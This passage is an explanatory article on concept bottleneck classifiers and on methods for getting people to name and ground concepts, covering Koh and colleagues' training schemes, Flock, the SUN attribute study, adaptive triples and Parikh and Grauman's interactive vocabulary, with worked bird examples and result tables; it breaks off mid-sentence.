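# Asking people for concepts to build interpretable classifiers

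## What is a concept bottleneck, and what are people asked to supply?

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as a species to a photograph of a bird or a severity grade to a knee x-ray. Modern classifiers usually learn to predict the label directly from the input, using many labelled examples. A concept bottleneck model works in two steps. It first predicts whether the input has certain concepts, which are properties that people can name and recognise, such as a hooked beak or a bone spur. It then predicts the label from those predictions alone, and this restriction is the "bottleneck".

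A concept bottleneck lets a person see which concepts a prediction rests on, and change the prediction by changing one of them. Unlike an ordinary classifier, it needs somebody to choose the concepts and tie them to the data. Annotators, who may be paid crowd workers or specialists such as radiologists, do that work. Methods differ considerably in how much of it annotators are asked to do.

### Two predictors in a row

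*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) writes the model as $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. The input $x$ is a list of $d$ raw features, such as measured columns or pixels. The concept predictor $g$ turns $x$ into $k$ concept values $\hat{c}$, and the label predictor $f$ turns those into a label $\hat{y}$. (A hat marks a prediction; $c$ and $y$ without hats are the true values.) Training requires triples $(x, c, y)$, while an ordinary classifier needs only pairs $(x, y)$, so people have to do extra work to supply $c$. After training, the model needs only $x$.

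An ordinary neural network needs little surgery to take this form. Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to $k$ units, one per concept, and train the whole network to minimise

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

where $L_Y$ penalises wrong labels, $L_{C_j}$ penalises wrong values of the $j$-th concept, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. If $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the concept term disappears and what remains is a classifier trained directly from $x$ to $y$. It still has a layer of $k$ units, but nothing ties any unit to a property that a person could recognise, so a radiologist has no "bone spur" value to look up.

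That formula trains both predictors jointly. Koh and colleagues also train them "sequentially", first $g$ and then $f$ on the outputs of $g$, and "independently", where $f$ learns from the true concept values and receives the outputs of $g$ only at test time. The choice affects how much information the concept values carry beyond what the concepts mean, a problem known as leakage.

Some similar designs lack the bottleneck. A network can predict concepts as a side output next to the label, but editing a concept then does nothing because the label does not depend on it. In another design, the label predictor receives both $c$ and $x$. Editing a concept then has some effect, but $x$ may still contain the original value of the property that the person changed. Older feature engineering also put intermediate quantities between input and label, but programmers wrote the functions that computed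 them, whereas $g$ learns its mapping from data.

### One bird, one wrong concept

Take an invented classifier that decides whether a photograph shows a bird of prey, using three concepts: hooked beak, webbed feet and long curved claws. Its label predictor is a logistic regression, which multiplies each concept value by a weight, adds the results and a constant $b$, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

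$$P(y = 1) = \sigma(w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + w_3 c_3 + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Suppose the photograph shows an osprey standing in shallow water, and the ripples around its toes lead the concept predictor to give "webbed feet" a probability of 0.8.

| | Weight | Predicted value | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooked beak | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Webbed feet | −4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Long curved claws | 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
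| Constant $b$ | −2 | | |
| Sum | | −1.1 | 2.1 |
| Probability of "bird of prey" | | 0.25 | 0.89 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier gets the osprey wrong. If a person looks at the feet, sees no webbing and sets that one value to 0, the classifier gives the right label. Changing the other two values would not have corrected the label, because raising beak and claws to 1 while leaving webbing at 0.8 only brings the probability to 0.45.

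In an intervention, a person replaces a predicted concept value with their own at test time, and the model recomputes the label. This doesn't change the weights or the concept predictor, so the model may well make the same mistake on the next osprey in shallow water. Giving a concept value requires less knowledge than giving the label. Koh and colleagues point out that many people who could not name a bird's exact species can tell the colour of its wing.

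Most published experiments on interventions involve no people. Koh and colleagues used an "oracle" that looked up the true concept value in the dataset, and *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still simulates the user the same way. Such experiments measure how much correct values help the classifier. They don't test whether a tired radiologist would supply correct values or notice which one is wrong, and few studies involve real users.

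### When the concepts are enough

The osprey was mislabeled because one concept value was wrong. Bad weights in the label predictor could also have caused the error, even if every concept value had been right. A third kind of error can't be fixed by correcting concept values or by training the label predictor further.

Suppose the same three concepts have to separate hawks from owls. Both have hooked beaks and long curved claws, and neither has webbed feet, so every bird in the collection gets the values $(1, 0, 1)$. With equal numbers of each, no label predictor can get more than half of them right. Anyone who looks at the faces in the photographs could do much better, because they would be using information in $x$ that is missing from $c$.

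A set of concepts is complete when this cannot happen, that is, when the concepts carry all the information in the input that bears on the label. In symbols,

$$y \perp x \mid c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad P(y \mid x, c) = P(y \mid c).$$

According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), concept bottleneck models rely on an implicit assumption that the input gives no further information about the label $y$ once the concept values $c$ are known. In statistical terms, $c$ is assumed to be a sufficient statistic for $y$. The paper adds that the models make no assumptions about causation. Koh and colleagues give the example of knee swelling, which does not cause arthritis. If the two are correlated closely enough, swelling can still serve as a concept, and correcting its value can still improve the predicted arthritis grade.

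Strict completeness is all or nothing, so it is not much use to someone building a classifier. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) instead scores completeness by how well the label, or the output of an existing model, can be recovered from the concept values alone. If the score is too low, users can try labelling more concepts, but the score doesn't show which concept is missing.

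How plausible it is that a concept set is complete depends heavily on the task. It is more plausible for arthritis grading, because doctors partly define the grade by bone spurs and narrowed joint spaces, so a list of those properties comes close to determining the label. It is much less plausible for machine maintenance. *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) treats real industrial concept sets as incomplete, since engineers do not know every way a machine can degrade and lack labels for many of the ways they do know. It also reports that some hybrid variants still predict a machine's remaining life accurately from a very incomplete set. But incompleteness may also affect what the concepts mean. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, name an insufficient concept set as one of two reasons why label predictors do better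 on predicted probabilities than on true concept values, even though the true values should be the better input.

### Where the design came from

Computer vision researchers were using the idea in the 2000s, before it was called a concept bottleneck, and they called the concepts "attributes". Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, used attributes to recognise animals for which the system had no training images. Their dataset pairs about 30,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal with a table from earlier psychological research, which records how strongly people associate 85 attributes with each kind. The system can learn to detect attributes from photographs of other animals, then use a new animal's row in the table to recognise it. The table gives values for each kind of animal, not each photograph (ISTA, *A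 dataset for Attribute Based Classification*, 2009), so a photograph that hides an animal's tail has the same tail attributes as one that shows it.

In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) computed 65 attributes, such as "bald" or "smiling", for the face in each of two photographs, then compared the two lists to decide whether the photographs showed the same person. This cut the error rate on a standard benchmark by about 24% compared with the previous best method.

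Kumar and colleagues suspected that many cues to a person's identity cannot be put into words, at least not briefly. Their second method therefore used "simile" classifiers, which detect that a mouth or a nose resembles that of a particular reference person. Similes alone cut the error by about 26%, and both methods together cut it by about 32%. If the 65 nameable attributes had covered everything relevant, and the detectors had measured them well, adding similes should not have helped. Some of the gain may make up for poor detectors, since accuracy ranged from 95% for "smiling" down to 64% for "wavy hair". Still, the result is an early sign that people may not be able to name everything a classifier could use.

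End-to-end neural networks soon overtook these systems in accuracy, and the attribute approach survived mainly where training examples were few. Two papers from 2020 gave it its present form. Koh and colleagues showed that a modern network with a bottleneck could perform nearly as well as an unrestricted one, and equally well on x-rays, and they made interventions central. Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, used the same two steps on hospital records, where the raw features are hundreds of billing and prescription codes but doctors think in terms of conditions such as anxiety. The literature has since grown, with about fifty papers in 2025 alone, according to *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

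### The jobs a person may get

"Asking people for concepts" can mean several different requests. Knab and colleagues separate two that earlier work had conflated. Concept semantics, or more plainly naming, means choosing the classifier's concepts and defining each one, which produces a vocabulary with descriptions. Concept grounding connects that vocabulary to patterns in the data, which produces a mapping that detects the concepts in new inputs. In the bird example, someone named "webbed feet" by listing it and describing what it covers, while the osprey was a grounding problem.

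Different people often do the naming and the grounding. Kumar and colleagues named the attributes themselves and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label the images. Workers marked the faces that showed a given attribute, such as "rosy cheeks", but were not asked whether it was a sensible attribute to look for. Three workers did each task, and only unanimous labels counted. This produced over 125,000 labels in a month for less than \$5,000.

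People can ground a concept by labelling cases, or by writing or helping to write a definition. In Lage and Doshi-Velez's method, the user starts each concept with one code that obviously belongs to it, and an algorithm proposes further codes for the user to accept or reject. For the concept of anxiety, a doctor would accept "generalized anxiety" and reject "other insomnia", even if including insomnia would improve the predictions. The concept counts as present if any of its accepted codes appears in the patient's record. Lage and Doshi-Velez argue that this suits doctors because judging one code is much faster than reading a whole chart to label one patient, and because doctors can easily think of an example or two but struggle to list the many less common drugs that are relevant.

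An algorithm can also find recurring patterns in the data first, and a person then looks at them and says what they are. Knab and colleagues recommend this approach when nobody knows in advance which concepts matter. It changes the person's task from recalling useful properties to recognising what a set of examples has in common.

People can also be asked to judge how much each concept matters for the label. Most concept bottleneck models are built without this judgement, and the weights 3, −4 and 2 in the bird example would normally come from training on labelled cases. Lampert and colleagues are an exception, since their table of associations specified what each animal should look like and replaced labelled photographs of it. An expert who knows which concepts are relevant may have a poor sense of their relative weight, so this request is worth keeping separate from naming concepts.

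Finally, people can correct errors. An intervention corrects one case at a time and leaves the classifier unchanged. Failure-based feedback means asking people for a concept, a reason or a correction only on cases the classifier got wrong, and using the answer to improve the classifier. In one version, discriminative feature feedback, a teacher names a property that separates the misclassified case from an earlier case the learner cited. Failure-based feedback is the main alternative to concept-first elicitation, where people supply concepts before, or independently of, any error.

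Few of the models in the literature were built by asking people for concepts. Knab and colleagues tabulate 108 models and list a human in the loop as a source of the concepts' meaning for seven. "Ground truth", meaning concept labels that came with the dataset, appears in 54 rows, and a language model or vision-language model in 50 (a row can list more than one source). Even among the seven, people did not always supply the concepts. Lage and Doshi-Velez simulated the user with a program that answered from a hand-made list. The survey describes Wang and colleagues (2023) and Stammer and colleagues (2024) as having users label patterns that an algorithm had already found.

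However, the 54 ground-truth rows required a great deal of human work. Radiologists assessed the bone spurs and joint spaces in Koh and colleagues' x-rays well before anyone thought of building this classifier. Model builders who start from such a dataset inherit its list of concepts along with its labels, so they never have to ask whether annotators could have named better concepts.

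## How do you get people to name useful concepts?

If a dataset comes without concepts, the most direct way to get them is to ask people, though researchers have also mined them from web text and language models can now write them. The simplest approach is to describe the prediction task and ask which properties matter.

*Flock* (Cheng and Bernstein, 2015) describes a system that builds classifiers from concepts that paid crowd workers suggest. When Cheng and Bernstein directly asked workers what makes a joke popular, they got answers such as "it makes me laugh" and "it depends on the person". The first restates the question, and two workers judging the same joke by it would each report their own sense of humour. The second is not a property of the joke. A usable concept is something a second person could check by reading the joke, such as whether it repeats a phrase.

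People can also name concepts that anyone can check but that are useless because they don't distinguish one example from another. In *Crowdsourcing Feature Discovery via Adaptively Chosen Comparisons*, Zou, Chaudhuri and Kalai (2015) asked ten workers to tag ten short videos from a dictionary of American Sign Language. The same bearded man in a grey sweatshirt performs every sign. The workers produced 33 tags about his hair, his clothes and his gesturing, and every tag fitted all ten videos equally well. A worker who tags one video at a time can't know that "bearded" applies to all of them.

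### Why comparing examples helps

Showing people two or more examples together removes the second problem, because they can't explain how the examples differ by naming a property that all of them share. Psychologists have also found that people tend to dwell on surface details when they see a single example, and notice more of the underlying structure when they compare two. This way of learning is called analogical encoding.

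Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, tested whether comparing cases helps novices learn negotiation strategies. People who compared two cases did markedly better than people who studied the same number of cases separately. In another experiment, more people used the strategy in a face-to-face negotiation when they had more help with the comparison. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparing analogous examples the best-established way to get learners to apply a principle to a new situation.

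Those learners were comparing cases that illustrate the same principle. Flock instead pairs examples with opposite labels and asks for a difference, so the psychology research supports the general idea of comparing examples more than Flock's exact question. Cheng and Bernstein observed the shallow joke answers but didn't report an experiment that varied only the form of the question. Zou and colleagues later ran a test closer to that, with tagging as one of the conditions.

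### From a pair of examples to a classifier

The builder starts by writing the task as a question, such as whether a Wikipedia article is good or mediocre, and uploads labelled examples. Each worker sees one random example from each class with the labels hidden, guesses which is which, and writes how they differ. In early versions, workers saw the labels and only had to give a reason. Cheng and Bernstein found that hiding the labels made workers think harder about the differences. Three workers look at each of 100 pairs, which gives 300 answers at about six cents each.

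Many answers repeat the same idea in different words. In a task about spotting liars on video, several workers wrote some version of "her eyes are shifty in the second video". The software splits each answer at sentence breaks and at words such as "and", then groups the pieces with k-means, an algorithm that sorts items into a preset number of clusters by similarity. Pieces are similar if they share pairs of adjacent words, and rarer pairs count for more. Cheng and Bernstein set the number of clusters to 50 because sorting the answers by hand had turned up roughly that many ideas.

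Other workers read one cluster at a time and rewrite it as a yes/no question. Each cluster gets three candidate questions, and another group votes for the best. The shifty-eyes cluster produced "Is this person shifting their eyes a lot?", which a stranger could answer, but also "Is it unnatural?", which doesn't mention the eyes. The voters also label five examples, and Flock uses those labels to check the work of later annotators.

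Clustering favours ideas that many people had. On the lying task, the procedure recovered 80% of the ideas that came up at least five times. Cheng and Bernstein say that finding the rarer but more informative suggestions is still an unsolved problem. Those may be the ones a builder could not have thought of alone.

The builder can now edit, drop or add concepts. Three workers judge each concept on the final list for each example, for a cent apiece, and the majority vote becomes the concept's value. Finally, a standard learning algorithm, such as logistic regression or a decision tree, learns from the labelled examples how much each concept should count. In the notation of concept bottleneck models, workers replace the concept predictor $g$, and the machine learns only the label predictor $f$.

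On average, collecting and condensing the suggestions cost \$35 per task and labelling cost \$12 per concept, so a classifier with ten concepts cost about \$155. Gathering suggestions took half a day, and labelling 200 examples took under three hours. Using the classifier is the larger expense, because workers must judge every concept for each new input. With ten concepts and three workers per concept, that costs 30 cents per input.

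To test whether labelling could be automated, Cheng and Bernstein enlarged the Wikipedia set to 1,000 articles and trained text classifiers on 200 labelled articles to predict each concept. The predictions matched the workers' values 84% of the time. But the average AUC, the chance that an article with the concept scores higher than one without it, was only 0.61, where guessing gives 0.5. Much of the 84% therefore probably comes from concepts that apply to most articles or to very few. The text classifier did no better than chance at predicting whether an article had reputable references. The final classifier graded 74% of articles correctly using only predicted values, compared with 78% using workers' values on the original set.

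### How well the concepts predicted

Cheng and Bernstein tried Flock on six tasks:

- telling paintings by Claude Monet from those by Alfred Sisley
- telling honest hotel reviews from fake ones
- telling "good" Wikipedia articles from "C-grade" ones
- picking out the popular jokes on Reddit
- guessing which answer a questioner on StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, would choose as best
- spotting lies in YouTube videos of a game in which players tell two truths and a lie

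Every dataset had equal numbers of examples from each class, so guessing would get half of them right. The figures below are the share of examples each method labelled correctly.

| Task | Examples | Workers guess the label | Machine, ready-made features | Machine, engineered features | Workers' concepts, machine weights | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 200 | 0.64 | 0.69 | – | 0.74 | 0.77 |
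| Hotel reviews | 200 | 0.65 | 0.87 | – | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Wikipedia | 400 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Jokes | 200 | 0.58 | 0.56 | – | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| StackExchange | 200 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Lying | 200 | 0.53 | – | – | 0.61 | – |

The ready-made features were pairs of adjacent words for text and a compressed colour summary for paintings. For two tasks, the researchers also programmed nine features by hand, such as the number of comments on an answer. The "workers' concepts" column uses ten concepts picked at random from the list. The hybrid combines these concepts with the machine features.

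When workers supplied concepts and a machine combined them, accuracy was about six percentage points higher on average than when workers supplied the label themselves. The gain was ten points for paintings and zero for Wikipedia. Workers could see the same examples in both conditions, so the improvement suggests that they notice relevant things but weigh them badly. Some of their concepts look like expertise, such as flowers and lilies as signs of a Monet, both of which do point to Monet in the data. Most concepts were weak individually, with an average correlation of 0.15 with the label, and the classifiers needed at least four before accuracy rose much.

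Hotel reviews are the exception to the general success. The workers had sensible ideas, including that honest reviews mention bad aspects of the stay and details only a guest would know. But a classifier using word pairs beat their concepts by 15 points, so the concepts were far from complete. Fake reviews may differ from honest ones partly through small shifts in word frequency across hundreds of texts, which nobody could see by comparing two reviews.

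The hybrid had the highest accuracy wherever Cheng and Bernstein tried it. It beat concepts alone by seven points on average, or by about four if hotel reviews are excluded. However, the hybrid is not a concept bottleneck, because the machine's features affect the predicted label without passing through any concept.

The datasets are small. An accuracy of 0.65 on 200 examples has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so a five-point advantage on jokes could be luck, even though both methods were tested on the same jokes. The stronger evidence is that machine-weighted concepts beat direct guesses on five of the six tasks and tied on the other.

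### People can name concepts without knowing which ones matter

Cheng and Bernstein also checked directly whether workers could have supplied the weights. For each task, ten workers independently ranked the ten concepts by importance. The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare these rankings with a ranking of the concepts by measured correlation with the label. Kendall's tau is the share of concept pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

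The six tasks scored between −0.184 and 0.156, with StackExchange at exactly zero. Ten concepts make 45 pairs, so even the best score means about 26 pairs were in the right order and 19 in the wrong order. For jokes, repetition had the strongest correlation, but workers on average ranked it last. Counting how many workers had suggested each concept also gave inconsistent results, with scores from −0.244 to 0.556.

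The measured order is itself unreliable on some tasks. The five strongest joke concepts had correlations between 0.09 and 0.21, and with 200 jokes each figure has a standard error of about 0.07. A fresh sample could easily change their order, so even a worker with perfect judgement would not have scored 1. Noise explains less of the poor ranking on Wikipedia, where a strong introduction had a correlation of 0.52 and the next concept 0.39, yet the workers' ranking was still close to useless. People often can't report which cues they rely on, so it isn't surprising that they struggle to rank them. If a builder has enough labelled examples, it makes sense to ask people for the concepts and estimate the weights from the data.

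### Sending workers to the classifier's weak spots

Random pairs draw attention to the most noticeable differences, which a classifier may already handle. Flock therefore has a second stage. A decision tree sorts examples through yes/no tests until each one reaches a "leaf", which assigns the label. If one leaf misclassifies more than 2.5% of all the training examples, which on Wikipedia means more than ten articles, workers compare new pairs drawn only from that leaf. Their suggestions become further tests at that point in the tree. The process stops when no leaf exceeds the error threshold or when new concepts no longer help.

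On Wikipedia, the first tests detected visible faults such as missing citations and very short sections. The tree did badly on articles without these faults. When workers compared only those articles, they named concepts about the content, such as how much detail an article gave. The new concepts improved performance by 12% at the nodes where they were added. Broad coverage of the topic was important for articles with broken links, while complexity was important for those without.

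Cheng and Bernstein did not compare this with adding an equal number of concepts from random pairs, so some of the 12% may come from having more concepts. The procedure lies between concept-first elicitation and failure-based feedback, because the classifier's errors determine which examples workers see, but nobody tells the workers about an error or asks them to explain one. A later system, AdaFlock, relies more heavily on misclassified examples.

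### What separates two groups of images?

A pair has a weakness because any two examples differ in many accidental ways. Patterson and Hays (2012), in *SUN Attribute Database*, ran into this problem while collecting concepts for photographs of places. They wanted a general vocabulary for describing scenes, not one designed for a single prediction task. The journal version, Patterson, Xu and colleagues (2014), in *The SUN Attribute Database*, explains how they chose a question.

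They chose one typical photograph for each of 707 kinds of scene and had workers describe the photographs one at a time. The descriptions fell into five types: materials, surface properties, activities the place allows, spatial layout, and objects. Workers then saw two groups of photographs and listed properties of each type that were present in one group and absent from the other.

Two photographs in each group worked best, since a property had to hold for at least two unrelated scenes to count as an answer. With one photograph in each group, workers named incidental things such as "treadmill" or "yellow shirt", which would be of little use for describing other places. With many, hardly any property was present throughout one group and missing from the other.

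Flock uses one example per side and accepts the accidental answers, because clustering and machine weighting can remove many of them later. Patterson and Hays got more general answers but still had to edit them heavily. They ran the task more than 6,000 times, merged near-synonyms such as "dirt" and "soil" by hand, and dropped properties that came up in under 1% of trials. They also left out objects and aesthetic judgements, and added spatial properties from earlier research that no worker had mentioned. The final list of 102 concepts therefore reflects the researchers' judgement as well as the workers'.

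### What do two of these three have in common?

Zou and colleagues show each worker three examples and ask for a property that two of them have and the third lacks. Writing $f(x) = 1$ when example $x$ has concept $f$ and 0 when it doesn't, a valid answer satisfies

$$f(x) + f(y) + f(z) = 2.$$

Asking what two of three examples share discourages answers that fit only one of them, such as the yellow shirt. Asking what sets one example apart from the other two would invite those answers. The two questions aren't equivalent, because people rarely mention what is absent. They rarely say, for example, that two faces are alike because neither person is wearing a green scarf.

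Random triples soon produce repetitive answers. In the sign language videos, 60% of the answers to random triples were about whether a sign uses one hand or two. Zou and colleagues therefore use earlier answers to choose each new triple. Once a worker names a concept, others label every example with it, and the algorithm then skips any triple that a known concept splits two against one. After "male" and "female" have been named, for example, workers only see three men or three women, so they have to name a different concept.

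Six objects are enough to show the procedure: a pen, a flower, a tree, a fish, a sparrow and an owl. Four concepts describe them: natural, plant, animal and bird. The six objects form 20 possible triples.

| Triple shown | Answer | Objects with the concept | Triples left to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, flower, tree | Natural | All but the pen | 10 |
| Flower, tree, fish | Plant | Flower, tree | 7 |
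| Flower, fish, sparrow | Animal | Fish, sparrow, owl | 1 |
| Fish, sparrow, owl | Bird | Sparrow, owl | 0 |

Four questions are enough to find all four concepts. For the first triple, a worker could equally have said "plant". Zou and colleagues call someone who always gives the broadest valid answer a generalist. If all the workers were generalists, only one of the 20 triples would produce "bird", because they would answer "natural" if the pen were added to the two birds and "animal" if the flower were. Finding that triple by picking at random would take 20 attempts on average.

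The example follows the first of two models that Zou and colleagues analyse. In this hierarchical model, concepts form a tree, and each object has every concept on the path from its position up to the root. When every branch splits in two, the adaptive method finds all $M$ concepts in exactly $M$ questions. Any method that fixes its questions in advance needs at least $M^2/12$ questions to have an even chance of finding them all, and at least $M^3/24$ if the workers are generalists.

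In the independent model, having one concept says nothing about having another, as with smiling and wearing glasses. If each concept is present in a fraction $p$ of examples, the chance that it splits a random triple two against one is

$$q = 3p^2(1-p),$$

because any of the three examples could be the one that lacks it. The adaptive method needs at most $M/q$ questions on average, since a triple that no known concept can answer yields either something new or nothing. With questions fixed in advance, the least noticeable concept comes up only when none of the other $M-1$ concepts splits the triple, and the average number of questions is at least

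$$\frac{1}{(1-q)^{M-1}}.$$

For 20 concepts that are each present in half the examples, the adaptive method needs at most 54 questions, while the other method needs more than 7,500.

That comparison assumes an unlimited supply of examples and workers who all notice concepts in the same order. Real workers notice different things, so random triples should do better in practice than the formula predicts. The count also leaves out labelling. Both methods eventually need the labels, but the adaptive method needs them before it can choose the next triple, so it can't collect hundreds of suggestions at once as Flock does. If workers label a concept wrongly, the algorithm may skip a triple that would have revealed a new concept.

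In experiments with 100 examples per dataset and 35 questions per method, the advantage remained but was much smaller. Zou and colleagues counted concepts that applied to neither almost all nor almost none of the examples, and that differed from one another on at least a tenth of them. On the sign videos, adaptive triples found 24.5 such concepts on average, random triples 12.5, adaptive pairs 11.5 and tagging 9. The gaps were narrower for faces and for a mixed set of ties, tiles and flags, but adaptive triples still found the most. Pairs did poorly because a few good concepts could distinguish every pair, which left no questions to ask.

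The experiments measured how many different concepts each method found and how finely they divided the examples, but not whether the concepts predict anything. The method doesn't use labels, so many of the 24.5 concepts might not help a classifier. Triples also have a theoretical limit. Zou and colleagues construct datasets in which larger comparisons are guaranteed to reveal a concept that smaller ones may never reveal, because people can always give a different answer.

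### Letting the machine point first

In all of these methods, a person notices a property and a machine later tests whether it helps. *Interactively Building a Discriminative Vocabulary of Nameable Attributes* (Parikh and Grauman, 2011) reverses the order. Its system first finds a way to divide the images that would help the classifier, and a person then names the property that separates the groups, if they recognize one.

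The system starts from images labelled by category and checks which categories the current concepts confuse. It takes a group of confused categories and looks for a boundary that splits their images into two well-separated sets. Each image is a point in a space of measurements, such as colours or overall layout, so the boundary also defines a direction from one side to the other. Annotators see a collage of 45 images arranged along that direction and try to name what changes from left to right. If they can name it, it becomes a concept that the classifier learns to use. If not, the system tries another boundary.

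Many useful divisions mean nothing to people. For example, annotators could not name one that put elephants, lions, polar bears and sheep on one side and gorillas, giraffes and giant pandas on the other. To avoid wasting annotators' time, Parikh and Grauman built a model that uses the position of a boundary to predict whether people will be able to name it. The model learns from boundaries people have already named, and did better than chance on both of their datasets.

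Parikh and Grauman tested the approach on eight kinds of outdoor scene and eight kinds of animal. Twenty Mechanical Turk workers named each candidate division and rated how obvious it was from 1 to 4. Parikh and Grauman then used these answers to simulate the interactive system, counting a division as nameable if its average rating was above 3. The resulting concepts classified animals better than a list that cognitive scientists had written. They classified scenes better than a list from earlier research when the measurements were colours, but worse when the measurements described layout. The layout measurements had been designed around the properties on that list, which gave it an advantage. A classifier that used every division, nameable or not, was more accurate than one that used only the nameable ones.

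Even when workers found a change obvious, they often disagreed about what it was. For the 50 most obvious divisions, about 12 of the 20 workers gave the same word, and for the 50 subtlest, about 6 did. The answers included "spotted" and "congested" but also "lonely", "unfriendly" and "educational establishments". Parikh and Grauman say that their method does not require people to agree on a name. That may be fine for recognising animals, but it is a problem if somebody has to correct concept values later. A person who thinks a concept means "lonely" when the system is detecting open space will sometimes enter the wrong value.

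The study design in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes a check for this. Nine annotators named 100 machine-found concepts from lists of words that occur unusually often with each one. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. For each concept, they rated two names from people, one from a language model, and two decoys that belonged to similar concepts. If a decoy rates as highly as the intended name, the intended name isn't specific enough to identify the concept.

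### Four questions about hawks and owls

The three concepts in the earlier bird example could not separate hawks from owls. The obvious missing concept is the owl's flat, round face, and each of the four kinds of question is a quite different way to look for it.

A Flock worker would see one hawk and one owl and have to guess which was which. Some would mention the face and others the branch or the light, but the labelled photographs would show which of these predicts the species. This is probably the quickest method when labels exist and two examples are enough to show the difference. The hotel reviews suggest it would do worse if the species differed only in how often they had some marking.

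Groups in the style of Patterson and Hays are chosen without using the label. If each side had two photographs drawn at random from an even mix of hawks and owls, the two species would end up on opposite sides only one time in eight. Most answers would therefore be about plumage, posture or background. This works well for building a general vocabulary to describe birds, but it is wasteful for solving one classification problem.

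Triples have better odds, because three-eighths of random ones contain two owls and a hawk. Workers might still mention flying or perching first. The adaptive method would remove such answers one at a time and should eventually reach the face, but by then workers would have labelled every photograph for several concepts unrelated to the species.

Parikh and Grauman's system would start with the confusion between hawks and owls. Whether it found the face would depend on the image measurements. If they captured only colour, the best way to separate the birds might be by dark and light backgrounds. Annotators would then correctly name a concept that fails on the next set of photographs.

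All four methods are limited to what people can see in the examples, and the experiments behind them relied on crowd workers, who mostly had no special knowledge of the task. The evidence against asking people directly comes from these workers, so it may not apply to specialists, who can draw on cases they have seen before. An ornithologist could probably name the owl's face without looking at the photographs.

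## How do people tell a classifier what a concept means?

After an ornithologist names "flat, round face" as the difference between owls and hawks, someone still has to ground the concept, which means giving the classifier a way to find it in a photograph. One way is for annotators to label which photographs show a flat, round face, so that a learning algorithm can work out what those photographs share. The other way is to list the raw features that count as signs of the concept. Listing only works if a single raw feature means something to people, so it suits diagnosis codes in hospital records but not pixels.

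A list of raw features defines a concept, whereas labels are only evidence of what the annotators had in mind. An algorithm can fit the labels by detecting some other property. The bird photographs used in most research on concept bottlenecks show how much that property can differ from the concept the annotators meant.

### Three ways to train on labelled cases

Koh and colleagues ground every concept with labelled cases. Their three training schemes differ mainly in what the label predictor $f$ learns from. In independent training, $f$ learns from the true concept values $c$, separately from the concept predictor $g$:

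$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}),\, y^{(i)}\big)$$

Sequential training keeps the same $\hat{g}$ but fits the label predictor to its outputs:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat{g}(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big)$$

Joint training minimises the combined loss given earlier, in which $\lambda$ weights the concept labels. As $\lambda$ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

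In the earlier example, the concept predictor gave the osprey in shallow water a 0.8 probability of having webbed feet. With independent training, the label predictor is trained only on 0s and 1s, so it hasn't learned how to interpret a 0.8. With sequential training, its training data include many 0.8s, so it can learn how much weight to give them. Joint training also lets errors in the predicted label change the concept predictor. If reporting "webbed feet" whenever there are ripples helped to identify species in the training photographs, joint training would push the concept predictor towards doing that.

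### Birds and knees

The bird task uses Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. The classifier names the species using 112 yes/no concepts about colours, patterns and shapes. The other task uses 36,369 knee x-rays from 4,172 people who have knee arthritis or are at high risk of it. The classifier predicts a severity grade from 0 to 3 using ten concepts about bone spurs, hardened bone and narrowed joint space in different parts of the knee.

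The table gives bird errors as percentages and knee errors as root mean square errors, which show roughly how far off a typical prediction is. For knees, grade errors are in grades, and concept errors are in standard deviations of the concept.

| Training | Knees: grade | Knees: concepts | Birds: species | Birds: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
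| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| End-to-end, no concept labels | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee data. On the bird data, independent and sequential training made between six and seven more errors per hundred photographs than the end-to-end network. Joint training eliminated almost two-thirds of those extra errors, but it also constrains the meaning of a concept value the least.

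The end-to-end network does not output concepts, so Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict them from its internal values. These classifiers made nearly three times as many concept errors on birds as the bottleneck models. So training on concept labels helped the bottleneck models learn information that a network doesn't reliably learn when trained only to name species.

Concept labels can also reduce the number of cases a classifier needs. With about a quarter of the x-rays, a sequential model predicted grades about as well as the end-to-end network did with all of them. Birds showed no comparable saving. To see when a saving is likely, Koh and colleagues analysed a simple case in which every relationship is linear. Excess error here means error beyond what random noise makes unavoidable. With $d$ raw features, $k$ concepts and a very large training set, their result amounts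 to

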